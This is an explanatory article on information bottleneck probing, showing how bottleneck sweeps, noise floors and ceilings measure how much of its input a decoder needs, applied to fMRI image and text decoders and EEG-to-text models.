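# Information bottleneck probing: measuring how little of its input a decoder needs

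## How a bottleneck sweep works

Information bottleneck probing measures how much of its input a decoder needs. A decoder is any system that turns recorded or internal activity into an output, such as a program that produces an image from a brain scan, or a small classifier that works out a word's part of speech from a language model's internal activity. An experimenter puts a narrow trained channel, the bottleneck, between the activity and the output, varies its width, and records how narrow it can get before performance falls. The idea comes from information theory, where *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) gave it a mathematical form. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a test for systems that reconstruct images and text from brain scans.

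Good performance alone doesn't show how much of its input a decoder needs. For example, a decoder might receive a scan of several thousand numbers and produce a convincing picture of the beach that the person in the scanner was looking at. The picture might depend on fine detail from all over the scan. Or the scan might supply little more than "outdoors, bright, a horizontal line", while an image generator trained on millions of photographs fills in the rest. The information a generator has about likely images before it receives any input is called its generative prior. A score for the finished picture doesn't separate the prior's contribution from the scan's.

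### The procedure

The experimenter first decides where to put the bottleneck. In many decoders, one model predicts a set of intermediate features from the scan, and a generator turns those features into an image. The bottleneck usually goes between the scan and the predicted features. Everything the decoder receives has to pass through the bottleneck, or its width doesn't limit the decoder's input. If a decoder takes in the scan along two separate paths, each path needs its own bottleneck, as Mayo and colleagues found with one of their image decoders. A nominal width of 10 then lets 20 numbers through.

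The bottleneck is a map, $g_L$, that takes an input $x$ and returns $L$ numbers, where $L$ is the bottleneck size. In the common linear case, each of these numbers is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the input. A small $L$ limits how many of these sums the decoder receives, but even a bottleneck of size 1 can draw on every point of the brain scan.

For each size the aim is the best score that any such map allows:

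$$\max_{g_L} \sum_i s\big(f(g_L(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one recording, $y_i$ is the corresponding image or text, $f$ is the rest of the decoder and $s$ is the measure of quality. In practice, researchers train the map jointly with the part of the decoder that follows it, using the decoder's original objective rather than $s$ itself. This objective is typically the squared error between predicted and true intermediate features. The generator at the end stays frozen.

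Joint training is laborious because someone has to rebuild each decoder around the bottleneck and rerun it at every size. It is easier to compress the input once with principal component analysis (PCA) and feed the result to the decoder, but PCA keeps the directions along which the recordings vary most, whether or not they relate to the target. If the largest variation in a set of scans came from head movement, a one-dimensional PCA bottleneck would keep the head movement and lose the information about the picture. Mayo and colleagues therefore accept PCA only as a rough estimate.

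The experimenter then scores the result on held-out data, meaning recordings not used in training, and repeats the process at many bottleneck sizes. This bottleneck sweep produces a curve of performance against size. Each point shows the performance that training reached at that size, which may fall short of the best possible. Poor optimisation therefore makes a decoder appear to need more of its input than it does. The curve also may not rise steadily, because a wide bottleneck has more weights that can overfit. A narrow one sometimes performs better on held-out data than the full input.

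Two more measurements give the curve a scale. The floor is the score a method reaches when its input carries no information about the target. Mayo and colleagues get it by replacing the brain data with random numbers from a normal distribution, then training and scoring exactly as before. The floor is rarely zero, since a generator that turns out plausible photographs will resemble the true photograph to some degree by luck and habit. The ceiling is the score a method reaches when its generator receives the true intermediate features instead of predicted ones. It shows how much the generator would lose even with perfect input. Some decoders have no ceiling of this kind, because they choose among candidate outputs and never predict intermediate features at all. (Neuroscientists also use "ceiling" for something else: Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, use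 it for an estimate of how reliable the brain data are, which caps how well any model can predict them.)

With a floor in hand one can compute the floor-adjusted score, the share of the gain over the floor that survives the bottleneck:

$$\text{floor-adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{full-input score} - \text{floor}}$$

The saturation size is the smallest bottleneck size whose score comes within a stated tolerance of the best or full-input score.

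### An invented example

A hypothetical image decoder scores 0.80 with its full input and 0.40 when random numbers replace that input. A sweep over four bottleneck sizes gives the following results.

| Bottleneck size | Score | Share of the raw full-input score | Floor-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 65% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 85% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.77 | 96.25% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 98.75% | 97.5% |

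The same data can give different saturation sizes under different criteria. Requiring 95% of the raw score sets the threshold at 0.76 and gives a saturation size of 20. Requiring 95% of the gain over the floor sets it at 0.78 and gives 50. The raw criterion is laxer because it includes the 0.40 that the decoder scores from noise. At a tolerance of 10%, both criteria give 20, so a saturation size means little unless its criterion is also reported. The result also depends on which sizes were measured. Nothing was measured between 20 and 50, so "50" means "somewhere from 21 to 50".

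Suppose the ceiling in this example is 0.90. The full input then closes four fifths of the gap between floor and ceiling, and better prediction of the features could raise the score by at most another 0.10. The saturation size doesn't depend on the ceiling, because it is measured only against the decoder's own score on the full input. A decoder that extracts very little from its input can saturate early because restricting the input can lower its score only slightly.

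The floor adjustment is unreliable when the full-input score is close to the floor. If the full-input score were 0.42 instead of 0.80, the denominator would be 0.02, and a measurement error of 0.01 would move the floor-adjusted score by fifty percentage points. In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) account for noise by choosing the smallest size beyond which the curve no longer rises within its error bars. They also propose skipping the sweep by training one deliberately wide bottleneck and estimating how many of its dimensions carry shared signal.

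### Bits, and the bottleneck they define

The curve that Gulati and colleagues examine plots mutual information, and the word "information" in the method's name refers to this quantity. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If $Y$ is a fair coin toss and $X$ is a witness's report of it, $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit when the witness is always right, about 0.53 bits when the witness is right nine times in ten, and 0 when the witness guesses.

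The central theorem here is the data-processing inequality: if $Z$ is computed from $X$ alone, with or without added randomness, then $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, applies this to bottlenecks, so a compressed representation cannot carry more information about the target than the original signal does.

Tishby and colleagues wanted to say which part of a signal is relevant, and their answer was to name a second variable and keep whatever bears on it. Their example is speech. A transcript takes up far fewer bits than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, so if the words are what matters one can discard nearly all of the signal and lose nothing. The general problem is to find a summary $Z$ of the input $X$ that minimises

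$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The left-hand term measures how many bits the summary retains about the input, which the objective penalizes. The right-hand term measures how many bits it retains about the target, which the objective rewards, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At $\beta = 0$ only the penalty remains, so every input maps to the same codeword. As $\beta$ grows, the best summary keeps finer detail. Sweeping $\beta$ traces out the whole trade-off.

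A bottleneck sweep imitates the information bottleneck objective, but replaces $I(Z;Y)$ with a performance score and $I(X;Z)$ with a number of dimensions. Both substitutions change what the sweep measures.

The data-processing inequality applies to information but not to scores. In the beach example, if the generator adds an umbrella because beaches in its training data tend to have them, and the real photograph has one too, the similarity score goes up. The picture still holds no more information about that photograph than the scan did. A high score is therefore compatible with very little information, which is why the floor matters so much.

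Limiting a bottleneck's dimensions fixes how many numbers get through, but not how much information each number carries. With unlimited precision, one number can carry any amount. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.52 and 0.17 gives the single number 0.5127, and anyone who knows the method can recover both. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved that in a noiseless network with continuous inputs and any of several common activation functions, the mutual information between the input and an internal layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights, regardless of the number of units in the layer. By the same reasoning, a noiseless linear bottleneck of size 1 already passes infinitely many bits.

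With discrete inputs, $I(X;Z)$ is finite but no more helpful. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), it does not depend on the network's parameters for a range of standard noiseless networks. If there are 1,024 equally likely scans and no two of them land on the same point in the bottleneck, $I(X;Z)$ is 10 bits whether the bottleneck has 1 dimension or 50, even though the score may have doubled. Conversely, a bottleneck with fifty dimensions holds only one bit if every dimension copies the same fair coin toss.

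Infinite information arises only with perfect precision, which no computer has, and Tishby and colleagues avoided it by assuming finite sets. But no constant converts $L$ into bits. An experimenter who wants to limit bits has to add noise to the channel or restrict it to a fixed list of codewords.

When the map into the bottleneck is linear, limiting its dimensions restricts which changes to the input can affect the output. Any change that leaves the $L$ weighted sums the same also leaves the output the same. With an input of 10,000 numbers and a bottleneck of size 20, at least 9,980 independent directions of change have no effect on the output.

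### Why the map is usually linear

That guarantee disappears once $g_L$ can be an arbitrary function. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* points out that when a network learns to copy its input through a narrow code, a powerful enough nonlinear encoder could give each training example its own index, stored as a single number, and learn nothing useful about the data. A pure index would fail on held-out data, but milder versions of the digit trick could still work there. A saturation size of 1 would then reflect how much information the encoder can pack into one number.

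A flexible map can also perform computation that researchers mean to attribute to the system under study. Ivanova and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better predicts activity in a brain area. A strong enough nonlinear map can turn early-layer features into late-layer ones by itself, and the difference in prediction vanishes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more extreme result. Its experiments fitted maps between the variables of a hypothesised algorithm and the internal activity of neural networks. With complex enough maps, the match was nearly perfect for every network, including networks that could not do the task. Mayo and colleagues keep their bottleneck linear to avoid adding meaningful computation to the decoder. A linear map's weights can also be projected straight back onto the input to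 see which parts of the brain the map uses.

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) acknowledges that a linear decoder can miss information in a more complicated format, but also counts the restriction as a strength, because a downstream neuron could directly read whatever the decoder finds. A linear map can also overstate the number of dimensions needed. The hour on a clock face is one quantity, but if the input encodes it as a position on a circle, no single weighted sum recovers it, because almost every value of the sum corresponds to two different hours. A linear bottleneck therefore needs two dimensions to preserve the hour, while a nonlinear one could use just one.

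*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) goes further and rejects the rule that researchers should always prefer simple probes (small models trained to predict a property from another model's internal representation). It argues that information theory doesn't distinguish a probe that finds structure from one that learns the task. This seems right when the goal is to measure how much information a representation contains, and Ivanova and colleagues likewise see no reason to insist on linear maps when the only question is whether the information is present. But a sweep is meant to measure width, which means little when the encoder has no limits.

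The practical effect of choosing a linear or nonlinear decoder varies. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), decoders had to identify the trial from neural activity in single brain regions. Performance stopped improving by ten dimensions, and often with far fewer. At three dimensions, the linear decoders did slightly better than the nonlinear ones, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. With more dimensions, they performed nearly equally well.

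### Sufficient, necessary, used

If a sweep saturates at size 5, some five-number summary of the input is enough to achieve the saturated score. This doesn't establish that the decoder needs the parts of the input summarized by those five numbers, or that the original decoder relied on them.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to distinguish what is sufficient, what is necessary and what the model actually uses. In the example, a model's internal state contains a binary answer $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. The first number is sufficient, because a bottleneck of size 1 that keeps it gets a perfect score. It is not necessary, because a newly trained decoder can read $y$ from the second number after the first is deleted. Which number the original model uses depends on how the model is connected internally. If it uses the first, deleting that number ruins its performance,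 even though the second still contains the answer. A sweep returns a saturation size of 1 regardless of which number the model uses.

Another reason a sweep cannot show what information the original decoder uses is that it trains a new decoder at each bottleneck size. The new decoder's performance shows what a decoder of that design can do with $L$ numbers, but the original was trained on the full input and may work differently.

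To test necessity, one has to remove every copy of the information. Jiang did this with small sequence models whose tasks included parity, which means tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. In a model with the Mamba architecture (an alternative to the transformer), a linear probe recovered parity from a single direction in a layer of 128 numbers, with an accuracy of 0.987. Jiang deleted that direction and trained a new probe, which scored 0.988. Repeating this until no linear probe could beat chance meant removing 72 directions on average in that architecture.

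The two kinds of deletion gave opposite results on parity and on a second task, tracking a sequence of permutations. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated under 4%, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the drop. Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%, which on its own would suggest that the models didn't need the information. In one training run, the model still solved parity as well as before after 23 directions were removed, although a new probe scored only 0.514, against a chance level of 0.5. The answer may have survived in a nonlinear form, which Jiang admits the method would not catch, so the method tests only whether a model needs the information in a linearly readable form.

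The standard way to test whether a system uses a piece of information is to alter that information while the system runs and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its principles for research on neural networks and cites human vision as a precedent. An object's category can be decoded across broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a case from vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' representations for others flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from these representations, but swapping them no longer changed the answer.

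Interventions can also mislead, even when they are guided by a linear map. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some trained linear maps pick out directions that mimic the variable a researcher is looking for by linking features with no causal connection in the model. In one case, intervening on the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

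## Images and text reconstructed from brain scans

Mayo and colleagues ran their sweeps on three published decoders. Two reconstruct the photograph a person in a scanner was looking at, and the third loosely paraphrases a story the person was hearing. Reconstructed images had been improving steadily, and Mayo and colleagues asked whether the decoders were extracting more information from the brain or whether image generators had just got better. With the image decoder they studied most closely, 50 numbers computed from the scan were enough to keep most of the original performance. They conclude that the decoders use very little of the neural signal, but a small bottleneck alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

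### Three decoders

All three decoders use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, or voxels, and records a value for each.

The image decoders were trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people viewing thousands of photographs of everyday scenes, each shown for three seconds. Each voxel has one number per viewing, which *NSD-Imagery* (2025) defines as the amplitude of the voxel's response to the image, relative to a blank grey screen.

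Ozcelik and VanRullen (2023) introduced the first image decoder, Brain-Diffuser, in *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion*. They used data from the four people who had completed every session, with 8,859 photographs per person for training and 982 for testing. They averaged the scans when someone had seen a photograph more than once. As input they used only the visual areas of the brain, which contained between 12,682 and 15,724 voxels per person, about 14,000 on average.

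Brain-Diffuser makes a picture in two stages. In the first, a linear regression predicts 91,168 features of a network that compresses and restores images, which turns them into a rough picture 64 pixels across. In the second, two more regressions predict features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. One predicts 197,376 numbers for the picture, and the other predicts 59,136 for its caption. An image generator then adds noise to the rough picture and removes it in 37 steps, using the CLIP features as a guide to what the scene should contain. Ozcelik and VanRullen trained only the regressions, because the generator had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images.

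The second image decoder, by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto (2023), works similarly but uses different components. It derives a coarse picture from activity in early visual areas, and features from a wider set of visual regions. A captioning model turns those features into a sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion combines the sentence with the coarse picture.

The text decoder, by Tang, LeBel and colleagues, in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, works in the opposite direction. It doesn't predict words from the scan. Instead, a language model proposes ways to continue the text so far, and an encoding model predicts how the person's brain would respond to each of them. The decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted responses best match the actual scan. Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out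 Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, write this as an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(S \mid R) \propto P(R \mid S)\,P(S)$$

Here $S$ is a sequence of words and $R$ is the brain's response. The encoding model supplies $P(R \mid S)$ and the language model supplies $P(S)$, so the generative prior is an explicit term in this decoder's formula.

The decoded text can convey a story's gist without reproducing its words. In one test story, the narrator says that she is twenty-three and doesn't have a driver's licence. The text that Tang and colleagues decoded from one participant at that point includes "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". In a second participant's text, someone gets a licence, and in a third's, someone asks a friend for a lift. Other passages are badly wrong. When the narrator and a stranger share a cigarette, one of the decoded texts describes a husband in hospital.

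### Where the bottlenecks went

In Brain-Diffuser, Mayo and colleagues replaced the three regressions with one map from the scan to $L$ numbers and another from those numbers to all three sets of features. When $L$ is 50, the same 50 numbers determine all 347,680 predicted features. They trained both maps together for 100 passes through the data, minimising the squared error in the features with weights of 1 for the rough picture, 2 for the caption and 4 for the CLIP picture features. If the second map is also linear, like the original regressions, this is known as reduced-rank regression. The training procedure changed along with the width, so a gap between the bottlenecked and original scores may partly reflect the new procedure.

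Only Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder needed two bottlenecks, one for the coarse picture and one for the caption. Mayo and colleagues trained the two bottlenecks separately and kept them equal in size.

The text decoder was harder to adapt because it never predicts features from the scan. Mayo and colleagues trained one map from brain activity to a short vector and another from that vector to the language model's representation of the words. They gave the short vector to the rest of the decoder in place of the scan. The instructions published with their code instead describe this step as learning compressed versions of the language model's representations, so it isn't entirely clear what the encoding model was fitted to.

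Some information also bypasses the text bottleneck. The original decoder uses the scan to estimate when words occurred as well as what they were, and Mayo and colleagues kept its timing model unchanged. The decoder therefore still gets information about the number and timing of words from the unrestricted recording, and only the choice of words goes through the bottleneck.

In the floor runs, the random input contains no information about the picture, so the map minimizes squared error by always predicting the average features of the training images. A floor image is roughly what the generator produces from those average features. Of the three decoders, only the text decoder has no ceiling.

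### How good the images are at size 50

Mayo and colleagues scored Brain-Diffuser's images with four measures. Pixel correlation compares images pixel by pixel, and SSIM compares small patches for brightness, contrast and structure. CLIP similarity compares the two images' CLIP features, and DreamSim uses a network trained to reproduce people's judgements of which images look alike. The floors and ceilings below are approximate.

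| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Published share of original performance at size 50 | Largest possible floor-adjusted score if the published share is raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% | 69% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% | 89% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% | 88% |

Mayo and colleagues write that, for images, about 20 numbers give most of the performance and about 50 give essentially all of it. This is a fair summary for SSIM and CLIP similarity, but on DreamSim a quarter of the performance is still missing at size 50. With a tolerance of 5%, the saturation size would be 50 or less on two measures and more than 50 on the other two. Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder showed a similar trend, though Mayo and colleagues give no matching percentages for it.

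It isn't clear whether these percentages are raw shares of the original score or floor-adjusted scores. The paper gives no formula, and the instructions for Mayo and colleagues' code don't mention subtracting a floor. The image figures make sense either way. The last column of the table shows how much the two readings could differ. If the DreamSim figure is a raw share, the floor-adjusted score is at most 69%, which would require the original decoder to have scored at its ceiling. With a more realistic original score of 0.50, it would be 64%.

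The original decoder probably performed well below its ceiling. Ozcelik and VanRullen report a pixel correlation of 0.254 for the full input, which is only about 31% of the way from the floor of 0.05 to the ceiling of 0.70. The bottleneck of size 50 therefore preserves most of a fairly modest result on this measure, and a better decoder of the same scans might need more dimensions to reach its best performance.

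The comparison is valid only if both teams measured pixel correlation the same way, and the SSIM results cast some doubt on that. Ozcelik and VanRullen report an SSIM of 0.356, which is above the ceiling of about 0.30 that Mayo and colleagues found. The two teams may have computed SSIM differently. Imperfect features could also score higher than the true ones, because SSIM penalizes blur only lightly. When Ozcelik and VanRullen scored only the rough first-stage pictures for one participant, SSIM rose from 0.367 to 0.437 and pixel correlation from 0.305 to 0.358, even though the pictures looked like vague silhouettes. Reaching 100% on SSIM at size 50 is therefore weak evidence that nothing visible was lost.

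Random inputs also scored higher than one might expect. They reached a CLIP similarity of 0.48 with no brain data, which is more than half of the ceiling value. This matters when comparing decoders, because a new generator could raise both this random-input score and the headline score without the scan contributing anything more.

### What gets through, and from where

Mayo and colleagues trained probes to recover each photograph's brightness, contrast, edge strength and largest-object category from Brain-Diffuser's bottleneck. Small bottlenecks already held most of what the probes could recover about the first three. Accuracy on object category started from a chance level of 1.6%, with 61 categories, and kept improving as the bottleneck grew. This helps explain why the number of dimensions needed depends on the measure. A score that depends on layout and brightness can level off while one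 that depends on the objects in the scene is still rising. Separate tests are needed to show whether the decoders recover much about a scene beyond its category.

Mayo and colleagues also projected the bottleneck's weights back onto the brain. Most of the weight fell on the parts of early visual cortex that respond to the edges of the visual field, and larger bottlenecks put more weight on the same areas without spreading to new ones. They would have preferred the decoder to use more of the brain, since later visual areas should represent objects in a form that is easier to use.

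Ozcelik and VanRullen had found that early visual areas had relatively more weight in their original regressions for predicting the features of the rough picture, while areas selective for faces, words, places and bodies had relatively more weight for predicting the CLIP features. This is compatible with a map dominated by early visual cortex, since the map shows where the total is largest and their finding concerns relative weight. But the original regressions evidently made some use of higher visual areas, and such a map could easily hide that.

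Weights are also a poor guide to where information is. Suppose voxel A records the signal plus noise, and voxel B records only that noise. The best decoder subtracts B from A, which gives B as much weight as A even though B alone carries no information about the picture. Conversely, if thousands of voxels carry the same weak signal, a decoder can spread its weight so thinly that none stands out on a map.

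### Is little of the brain used?

A bottleneck of size 50 passes 280 times fewer numbers than the scan contains, a figure Mayo and colleagues round to 300. Each of the 50 numbers can be a weighted sum of all 14,000 voxels, so the reduction does not by itself support their claim that the decoder uses a small part of the recording.

An idealised example shows how much this matters. Let every one of 14,000 voxels record the same weak signal, with variance 0.01, plus its own independent noise, with variance 1. A single voxel is nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.10 with the signal. Averaging $n$ voxels leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by $n$, so the average correlates with the signal at

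$$\rho_n = \sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 1/n}}$$

For all 14,000 voxels this is 0.996. For 50 voxels it is 0.58.

The average of all the voxels is one number, so it fits through a bottleneck of size 1. If the signal and the noise are Gaussian, that number preserves all the information the 14,000 voxels contain about the signal, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 0.01 \times 14{,}000)$, or about 3.6 bits. Fifty voxels contain about 0.3 bits. A sweep would return a saturation size of 1, but this would not mean that the decoder was using only 1/14,000 of the scan, or that someone could discard all but a handful of voxels.

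The fraction 50/14,000 therefore doesn't measure how much of the information the decoder uses, or even what share of the voxels. The example also doesn't imply that a decoder needs every voxel it uses. Its voxels are so redundant that averaging only half of them would still give a correlation of 0.993. Real voxels respond to different things, and neighbours share some of their noise, which limits what averaging can achieve. But fMRI responses to a single image are noisy enough that it makes sense for a decoder to pool many voxels, and a linear bottleneck of any size allows this.

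The sweep does establish a limit on the variety of the output. At size 50, every picture that Brain-Diffuser produces is a function of 50 numbers, apart from the generator's own randomness, and by most measures those pictures are nearly as close to the originals as before. The 50 numbers could still carry many bits. Each is stored as a 32-bit number, so together they nominally have room for 1,600 bits, while picking out one of the 982 test photographs takes fewer than 10.

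### Effective dimension

Mayo and colleagues were aware that a bottleneck might not use all its dimensions, so they also estimated its effective dimension. They applied principal component analysis to the bottleneck's values and counted how many components it took to account for 95% of the variance. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the components, this is

$$d_{95} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \le k} \lambda_i \ \ge\ 0.95 \sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}$$

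For Brain-Diffuser's bottleneck of size 50, the result was about 16. For the scans themselves it was 2,257.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise adds variance too. In the example of the 14,000 voxels, only one dimension carries signal, and it accounts for 1% of the total variance. Reaching 95% of the variance takes 13,293 components, almost all of them noise. Some of the 2,257 dimensions in the real scans must also be noise. A sweep of one decoder can't show how many of them respond reliably to pictures, because that depends on the scanned signal.

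The effective dimension of 16 also depends on how the bottleneck's dimensions are scaled, which can change without affecting the decoder's output. For example, a bottleneck with two uncorrelated dimensions, each with variance 1, has an effective dimension of 2. Multiplying the first dimension by 10 and dividing the weights that read it by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the first dimension now has 99% of the variance and the effective dimension falls to about 1. Training discourages extreme rescaling by penalising large weights, but nothing fixes the scale at a meaningful value. A dimension with little variance can also have a large effect on the picture. The figure of 16 is best read as a rough sign that the bottleneck didn't spread its variance evenly over 50 dimensions.

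### The text decoder

The text decoder takes about 90,000 numbers from the whole brain as input. With a bottleneck of size 1,000, Mayo and colleagues report that it recovered 50% of the original performance by BERTScore, 26% by BLEU and 20% by METEOR. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, and METEOR also counts related word forms and synonyms. The results are averages over four tasks, in which people listened to a story, imagined telling one, watched a film without speech, or listened to one of two speakers talking at once.

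The 50% here must be a floor-adjusted score, because random input already gets a BERTScore of about 0.79 and half of any full-input score would be at most 0.50. The floors for BLEU and METEOR, about 0.18 and 0.14, also make it implausible that those percentages are unadjusted. This makes it more likely that the image percentages are floor-adjusted too, but the paper could have calculated the two differently.

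In the passage that Mayo and colleagues print, two women who have just met discover that they both moved to Florida from further north and both went to college. With a bottleneck of size 1, the decoder produced "i went to the bathroom and i was crying" for two of the three participants. With so little input, the language model seems to rely on its prior and produce a story that is likely in general. At size 100, one participant's text describes someone moving to another state for college. The full-input text for the same participant describes two people at a university who have recently moved. The size-100 text captures the topic, but it is hard to tell by eye how much more the full input adds.

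The bottleneck of size 1,000 had an effective dimension of only about 5 to 20, depending on the participant. Mayo and colleagues take this to mean that the decoder uses little of the neural signal. But the same bottleneck lost half of the gain over the floor. If only 20 of the 1,000 dimensions were in use, lack of width can hardly explain the loss. It seems at least as likely that training failed to find useful dimensions, or that the altered decoder was worse to begin with. Low-variance dimensions that the 95% criterion ignores could also contribute.

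Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that scores this close to the floor can vary little across a sweep of bottleneck sizes. They warn that the method may then overstate the bottleneck size a decoder needs. A small difference in score determines where the curve appears to flatten.

A scan can still contribute information when the score is near the floor. Antonello and colleagues ran a close variant of the same decoder on scans of three people listening to a story. They compared its BERTScore with the scores of texts that the language model had generated without brain data. On average, the decoded texts scored 16 standard deviations above that baseline. BERTScore gives almost any two passages of conversational English a fairly high score, so a difference that looks small on its scale can be very reliable.

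They also estimated how much information the encoding model could extract from a scan, by having it pick out the passage of speech the person had heard from among more than 140,000 others. If the right passage ranks near the top, the scan has ruled out nearly all the alternatives. For one participant, the average was 11.1 bits per two-second scan, enough to narrow about 2,200 equally likely passages down to one. Using a larger language model in the encoding step raised this to 13.9 bits. These estimates rely on extrapolating from a fitted curve whenever the right passage came first, and neighbouring scans respond to overlapping speech, so one can't add up the bits across a whole story. The estimates also measure how well the encoding model recognises a passage, which is easier than generating it. Even so, 11 bits per scan is hard to reconcile with the idea that the language model invents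 most of the decoder's text and the brain adds almost nothing.

### Decoders that do as well on noise

Some decoders that produce text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, have a more basic problem. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a well-known design in which a small network turns EEG from people reading sentences into input for a pretrained language model. They trained it once on EEG and once on random numbers, tested each version on both kinds of input, and repeated the experiment with three language models.

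They also changed how the decoder was scored. Earlier work had used teacher forcing, which gives the language model the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. This is normal in training, but in a test it gives the model most of the sentence. The table shows BLEU-1 scores for decoders trained and tested on the same kind of input. BLEU-1 is based on the percentage of generated words that appear in the true sentence.

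| Language model | EEG, no teacher forcing | Noise, no teacher forcing | EEG, teacher forcing | Noise, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.69 | 14.22 | 39.31 | 39.69 |
| Pegasus | 8.47 | 9.06 | 38.18 | 39.17 |
| T5 | 16.64 | 15.54 | 43.50 | 43.63 |

Teacher forcing roughly tripled or quadrupled the scores. Without it, the BART decoder often started its sentences with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. Replacing the EEG recordings with noise barely changed the scores, even when the input was swapped only at test time. A version trained on EEG scored 13.87 when tested on noise, and one trained on noise scored 14.05 when tested on EEG.

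The only hint of a real signal is that T5, without teacher forcing, scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise. The advantage was half as large with a second selection of reading tasks, and Jo and colleagues give no error bars for it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, later ran noise controls on eight models with the same recordings and found no statistically reliable difference between EEG and noise for any of them. T5 again scored slightly higher on EEG, 16.59 against 15.50, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a weak effect.

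A bottleneck sweep would be pointless for a decoder like the BART one, because its full-input score is below the floor and there is no gain for a bottleneck to preserve. The fMRI decoders score above the floor with their full input, so the size of their bottleneck is worth measuring.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the recordings were to blame. EEG changes from day to day as electrodes shift and attention wanders, and in the existing datasets no one read the same sentence again in a later session. In their new dataset, participants silently repeated each sentence 4 or 16 times over several days. They also replaced BLEU with the correlation between features predicted from the EEG and a language model's features for the sentence. On this measure the BART decoder scored 14.92% with EEG and 5.96% with noise, and the other seven models had similar gaps.

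This is encouraging, but the noise scores need checking. For all eight models, the noise score listed for the new dataset matches the one for the old dataset to two decimal places. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the old scores may have been carried over. Participants also repeated the sentences across sessions, and Zhang and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by session, so a decoder could have succeeded by recognising sentences from its training data.

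### Choosing the noise

Whether a floor (the decoder's score on random input) is right depends on what the random input preserves from the real recordings. Brain recordings of spoken or written sentences vary in length, and longer recordings tend to go with longer sentences. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) points out that a decoder can therefore score above chance on random numbers if each noise recording keeps the length of the original. Researchers who measured the floor with noise of one fixed length would miss this shortcut and attribute to brain activity the part of the score that came from length.

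A decoder may do badly on random numbers simply because they look nothing like brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) therefore adds a second control for a decoder that reads magnetic signals from the brain. It assigns the representations that the decoder computed from real recordings to the wrong words, so the input stays realistic but no longer corresponds to the target. *Brain-to-text*, an earlier study of people with electrodes on the surface of the brain, used a similar control. It shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place, to measure how well a language model and a dictionary could do without matching brain data.

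The length problem is less likely to affect the image floors that Mayo and colleagues measured, because every photograph gives a list of voxel values of the same length. Testing shuffled scans as well would still have been useful. They keep the strong correlations between neighbouring voxels, which independent random numbers lack, so the comparison would show whether the floor depends on those correlations.

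*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the practices that Jo and colleagues recommended in a follow-up paper: random input with the same dimensions as the EEG, tests without teacher forcing, and confidence intervals and effect sizes for every comparison. Confidence intervals and effect sizes would also help with bottleneck sweeps, because the numerator, denominator and floor of a figure such as "95% of original performance" are all uncertain.

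### Limits and reporting proposals

Mayo and colleagues note several limits of their method. Each decoder has to be rebuilt, and a decoder with several steps may offer more than one place to insert the bottleneck, where the choice can affect the result. Linear bottlenecks also can't be narrower than a single number. To go below that, they suggest limiting the channel to a fixed set of codewords, though they doubt that very small bottlenecks are interesting when the aim is to explain more of the brain. They also consider the available measures of image and text quality a weak point, since high floors and low ceilings can leave a narrow range in which to compare decoders.

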